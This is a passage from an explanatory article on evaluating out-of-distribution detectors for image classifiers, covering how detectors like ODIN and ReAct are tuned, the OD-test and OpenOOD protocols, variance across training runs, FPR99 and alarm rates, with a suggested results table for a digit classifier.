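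That conclusion covers only OOD sets from sources other than CIFAR-10, because the experiment included no held-out classes. The best settings they list for a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes suggest that held-out classes would behave differently. The best perturbation size was 0.0002 for the 20 held-out classes and 0.0026 for Gaussian noise, 13 times as large. They do not report ODIN's results on the held-out classes with the noise settings. Even with its best settings, ODIN beat MSP by only three points on these classes, so a modest loss from poor tuning could cancel the gain.

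Noise also gave little guidance in the experiment itself. On WRN-28-10, the settings tuned on four of the five photograph sets had perturbation sizes from 0.0005 to 0.0011, but all had an FPR95 of 0.0% on both kinds of noise, so the noise results could not identify the best setting for photographs. On MNIST, MSP and ODIN did equally well on noise, so the results did not even indicate whether a temperature of 1 or 1,000 was better.

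### Tuning on noise by design

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, tuned on noise deliberately. They had noticed that OOD images often produce a few very large activations in the layer before the logits. Their method caps every activation h in that layer at a value c,

h′ = min(h, c)

and computes the logits from the capped values. They set c to a percentile p of the activations that ID images produce. With p = 90, for example, 90% of those activations lie below the cap. To choose p, they tried seven values on images of Gaussian noise and kept the one with the lowest FPR95, which was 90.

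The table shows results with the same values on real photographs, using an ImageNet classifier and averaging over four OOD sets. The detector's score combines all the logits.

| Percentile p | FPR95 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 34.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
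| 10 | 74.7% | 1.2% |

The value chosen on noise was also the best on the photographs. Sun and colleagues had reason to expect this because they had found that noise produces the same pattern of uneven and occasionally very large activations as real OOD images. Noise can also be generated without collecting data, and tuning on it uses no information about the test images.

However, this was an easy case. The method has one parameter, and either neighbouring value, 85 or 95, would have removed most of the improvable error. The four test sets (plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and textures) also came from collections other than ImageNet. Held-out classes may not produce such large activations, since their images resemble the training images. Noise would then be a poor way to choose the cap.

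*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* also objects that noise has a parameter of its own, the noise level. Results varied considerably with this level, and researchers who tune on noise seldom explain how they chose it. The paper compares tuning on noise with tuning on training images that have small adversarial changes and tuning on classes held out of the training data. Held-out classes consistently worked better for detectors with many parameters. All three methods gave similar results for detectors with few parameters, which fits ReAct's success with noise.

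The held-out-class method needs no outside data. For a digit classifier it could run as follows:

1. Pick two digits at random and train a network of the usual design on the other eight.
2. Treat the two missing digits as OOD, and measure the detector's AUROC or FPR95 for each candidate setting.
3. Repeat with other random pairs, average the results for each setting, and keep the best one.
4. Use that setting with the original classifier, which knows all ten digits.

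Holding out too few classes gives the detector little variety to learn from, while holding out too many makes the practice networks unlike the final one. The paper therefore treats the number of held-out classes as another setting and chooses it using freshly drawn images. The method also assumes that a good setting for one network suits another. A percentile such as ReAct's p should transfer better than a fixed activation value, because the size of activations can differ between networks. If the final test uses a held-out digit, the evaluator must keep that digit out of the tuning as well.

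### OD-test: three datasets instead of two

Shafaei and colleagues call their three-dataset procedure OD-test. With MNIST as the source of ID images and MSP as the detector, one round could look like this:

1. **Source.** Train the classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits and set aside another 10,000.
2. **Tuning.** Take a second dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST, and find the MSP threshold that best separates it from the digits set aside.
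3. **Test.** Keep that threshold, and measure accuracy on MNIST test digits and a third dataset, such as notMNIST. Both groups count equally, so guessing scores 50%.
4. **Repetition.** Go through all permitted combinations of tuning and test datasets and average the accuracies.

The procedure is most revealing for a binary classifier, a network trained to tell the source images from the tuning images. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it had seen, usually after a few passes through the data, but its accuracy on a third dataset averaged 68% with either of two network designs. It had learned to tell those two datasets apart, which is of little use when OOD images come from somewhere else. In general, the more freedom a detector had to fit the tuning data, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

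Some simple detectors did well on MNIST. One measures the distance in raw pixels from an image to its nearest neighbours in the training set, and it matched or beat the other methods on small images. Another rejects images that an autoencoder reconstructs with unusual error, and its accuracy on MNIST was nearly perfect. On larger and more varied images, the nearest-neighbour detector's accuracy fell towards 50%, and the autoencoder also became much worse. ODIN did best on those images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

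A new detector for digits should therefore at least beat the nearest-neighbour rule, which needs no neural network. Success on digits is no reason to expect success on photographs. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on the order of the scores, so a detector may rank the third dataset correctly and still lose accuracy because the threshold chosen on the second dataset does not suit it. Reporting AUROC on the third dataset as well would show whether the ranking or the threshold caused the loss.

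### Keeping tuning classes out of the test

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues similarly require that the OOD images for tuning share no classes with those for testing, and they criticise the many papers that tune on the test images themselves. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, evaluators tune on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. They keep the setting with the highest AUROC and leave all these images out of the test.

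The OpenOOD rule is weaker than OD-test in one respect. Other TinyImageNet classes remain in the test, so a detector can still benefit from features shared by the whole collection, such as the way its makers resized the photographs. Lee and Kang's fitted rule did pick up characteristics of particular datasets, so the risk is real. For digits, an evaluator who tunes on the letters A to M and tests on N to Z satisfies the OpenOOD rule. Tuning on Omniglot and testing on EMNIST letters also changes the source, although both sets contain Latin letters. Removing the Latin alphabet from Omniglot would separate the two sets more cleanly.

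Researchers still sometimes tune detectors separately for each test set. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) chose the best setting independently for each type of image artefact, from as many as 695 settings for a nearest-neighbour detector. It also found that the choice of layer can reverse a trend, as red ink marks were easier to detect than purple or black ones with most layers but not all. The best of 695 results will look good partly by luck, which will not carry over to new images.

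### Training details that change the ranking

Careful tuning cannot make a comparison reliable if the result depends on the particular network trained. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) compared seven detectors, varying one detail of the experiment at a time. The table covers residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set. The last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC.

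| What they varied | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gap, nearest neighbours | Gap, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (10 runs) | 92.7% ± 0.3 | 50.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Split into training and test images (10 runs) | 94.4% ± 0.2 | 11.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Public implementation of the network (3) | 92.9–94.5% | 4.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Data augmentation (6 kinds) | 83.6–94.8% | 31.5 points | 11.7 points |
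| Random choice of 10,000 OOD images (100 draws) | same network | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

The nearest-neighbour detector, which here measures distance in the network's features, ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors depending only on the seed. This variation did not show up in the classifier's accuracy. Stopping the training a few epochs earlier or later could also change the ranking. The choice of OOD images hardly mattered, so training more networks improves reliability much more than adding images of the same kind.

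Szyc and colleagues explain that training determines the boundaries between classes but not the shape of each class in feature space. Feature-based detectors must model that shape, here from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions. Logit-based detectors varied much less between seeds than feature-based ones.

The instability is not universal. Zhang and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10, and its average AUROC on far-OOD data had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over three training runs. They used a smaller network, with 512 features, and trained it for a fixed 100 epochs, which may explain the difference. Still, nobody can tell in advance whether a given training recipe will be stable. On MNIST, the five runs by Abdelzad and colleagues suggest a spread of less than one point for MSP, but this is not evidence about detectors that use features.

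The number of runs determines how precisely an evaluator knows the average. If the results are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

mean ± t · s / √n

where t depends on the number of runs n. The margin is about 2.5s for three runs, 1.2s for five and 0.7s for ten. To compare two detectors, an evaluator should run both on the same trained networks and calculate this interval for the difference in each run. A network on which every detector does badly then does not blur the comparison.

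### One result per test set

An average over OOD sets depends on which sets the evaluator includes. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network with 150 OOD sets. AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100%, so an evaluator could get almost any average in that range by choosing which sets to include.

Easy test sets make averages more misleading because anyone can generate more of them. If a digit detector has an AUROC of 100% on four easy sets and 80% on held-out digits, its average is 96%. Adding five more kinds of noise, each also detected with an AUROC of 100%, raises the average to 98%, though the detector is no better. An average can also hide a weakness on the one set that matters, as ODIN's did for held-out classes. Reporting each set separately avoids both problems, and readers who want an average can calculate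 one that suits their application.

### FPR99 and the cost of rejected digits

At the FPR95 threshold, the detector rejects one genuine digit in 20. If rejections are independent, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of rejecting at least one digit on an eight-digit form. At the FPR99 threshold, the chance is 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). Krumpl and colleagues argue for reporting FPR99 beside FPR95 because a sorting machine that discards 5% of good food is rarely acceptable.

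The stricter threshold can change which detector looks better. In their experiments, OpenMax, which replaces softmax with a version that includes a probability for "unknown", had a slightly better average FPR95 than ODIN (32.0% compared with 33.9%) and a higher AUROC (91.3% compared with 86.5%). But its FPR99 was 71.4%, while ODIN's was 49.5%. ODIN is therefore the better choice for someone who needs to keep 99% of good inputs, even though the usual measures, FPR95 and AUROC, both favor OpenMax.

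Estimating FPR99 requires many ID images, because only the lowest-scoring 1% determine the threshold. With 10,000 MNIST test digits, that is 100 images, and the share of future digits above the threshold has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is precise enough. With 1,000 digits, only ten images determine the threshold and the standard error is 0.3 points, so a detector meant to reject 1% of digits might easily reject 1.5%.

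### How many alarms are real

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 1% of OOD inputs will reject 99 OOD inputs, but it will also reject 495 of the 9,900 digits. Five out of six of its 594 alarms will therefore be false.

With π as the share of inputs that are OOD, and TPR and FPR as the shares of ID and OOD inputs accepted, the share of alarms that are real is

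π(1 − FPR) / [π(1 − FPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TPR)]

The table applies this to 10,000 inputs.

| OOD inputs | ID accepted | OOD accepted | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 450 | 990 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 495 | 99 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | about 500 | about 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 95 | 49% |

The last row shows a lower threshold for the same 1-in-100 mixture, which saves 400 checks but lets four more OOD inputs through. The higher threshold is therefore worth using only if missing one letter is worse than doing 100 extra checks. That depends on what happens to the form next, so no benchmark can determine it.

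Some false alarms are useful because they flag images that the classifier got wrong. Liang and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 images. Their DenseNet classified 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. A detector for digits will likewise reject some that the classifier misread, and a person can correct those labels.

Estimating π requires somebody to inspect a random sample of real inputs, including accepted ones, because checking only the alarms reveals false alarms but not missed letters. Zhang, Deng and Zheng propose a way to predict AUROC without labels. Their method models the scores of the unlabelled inputs as two groups, measures the distance between them, and converts it into an AUROC with a formula fitted to labelled datasets. Their main tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and two of the method's three versions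 became less accurate when the numbers were unequal, so inspecting a sample is safer when only 1 input in 100 is OOD.

### A results table for a digit classifier

The table below separates the different kinds of evidence. Empty cells are for results, each given as a mean and standard deviation over at least five training runs.

| OOD set | Images | Best simple statistic: AUROC | MSP: AUROC, FPR95, FPR99 | New detector: AUROC, FPR95, FPR99 |
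|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set, marked as such | | | | |
| Each held-out digit (ten rows) | about 1,000 each | | | |
| EMNIST letters except O and I | 19,200 | | | |
| EMNIST O and I | 1,600 | | | |
| Omniglot, matched to MNIST, without look-alikes | | | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | | | |
| Uniform noise, for comparison with older papers | 10,000 | | | |

Readers can compare the row for the tuning set with the other rows to see how far the results fall on unseen sets. The rows for held-out digits come from classifiers with nine outputs, and the other rows come from the classifier that people will use. A note above the table should give that classifier's accuracy, the number of settings tried and the source of the threshold. Pass-or-fail checks, such as those on blank images and damaged scans, belong in a separate list that names every failure.

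Readers can put these questions to a published table:

- Which OOD images did the researchers use to choose the settings, the layer and the last training epoch, and do any test images come from the same collection?
- How many settings did they try, and did the competing detectors get the same amount of tuning?
- Is there a row for new classes in the same format as the training data, and how much does the detector improve on MSP there?
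- Is the improvement larger than the variation between training runs?
- How well would average brightness or file size do on each set?
- Does FPR at 95% mean the share of OOD inputs accepted, or the share of ID inputs rejected as in OpenOOD?
- How many alarms a day would the detector raise at the expected share of OOD inputs, and who would check them?
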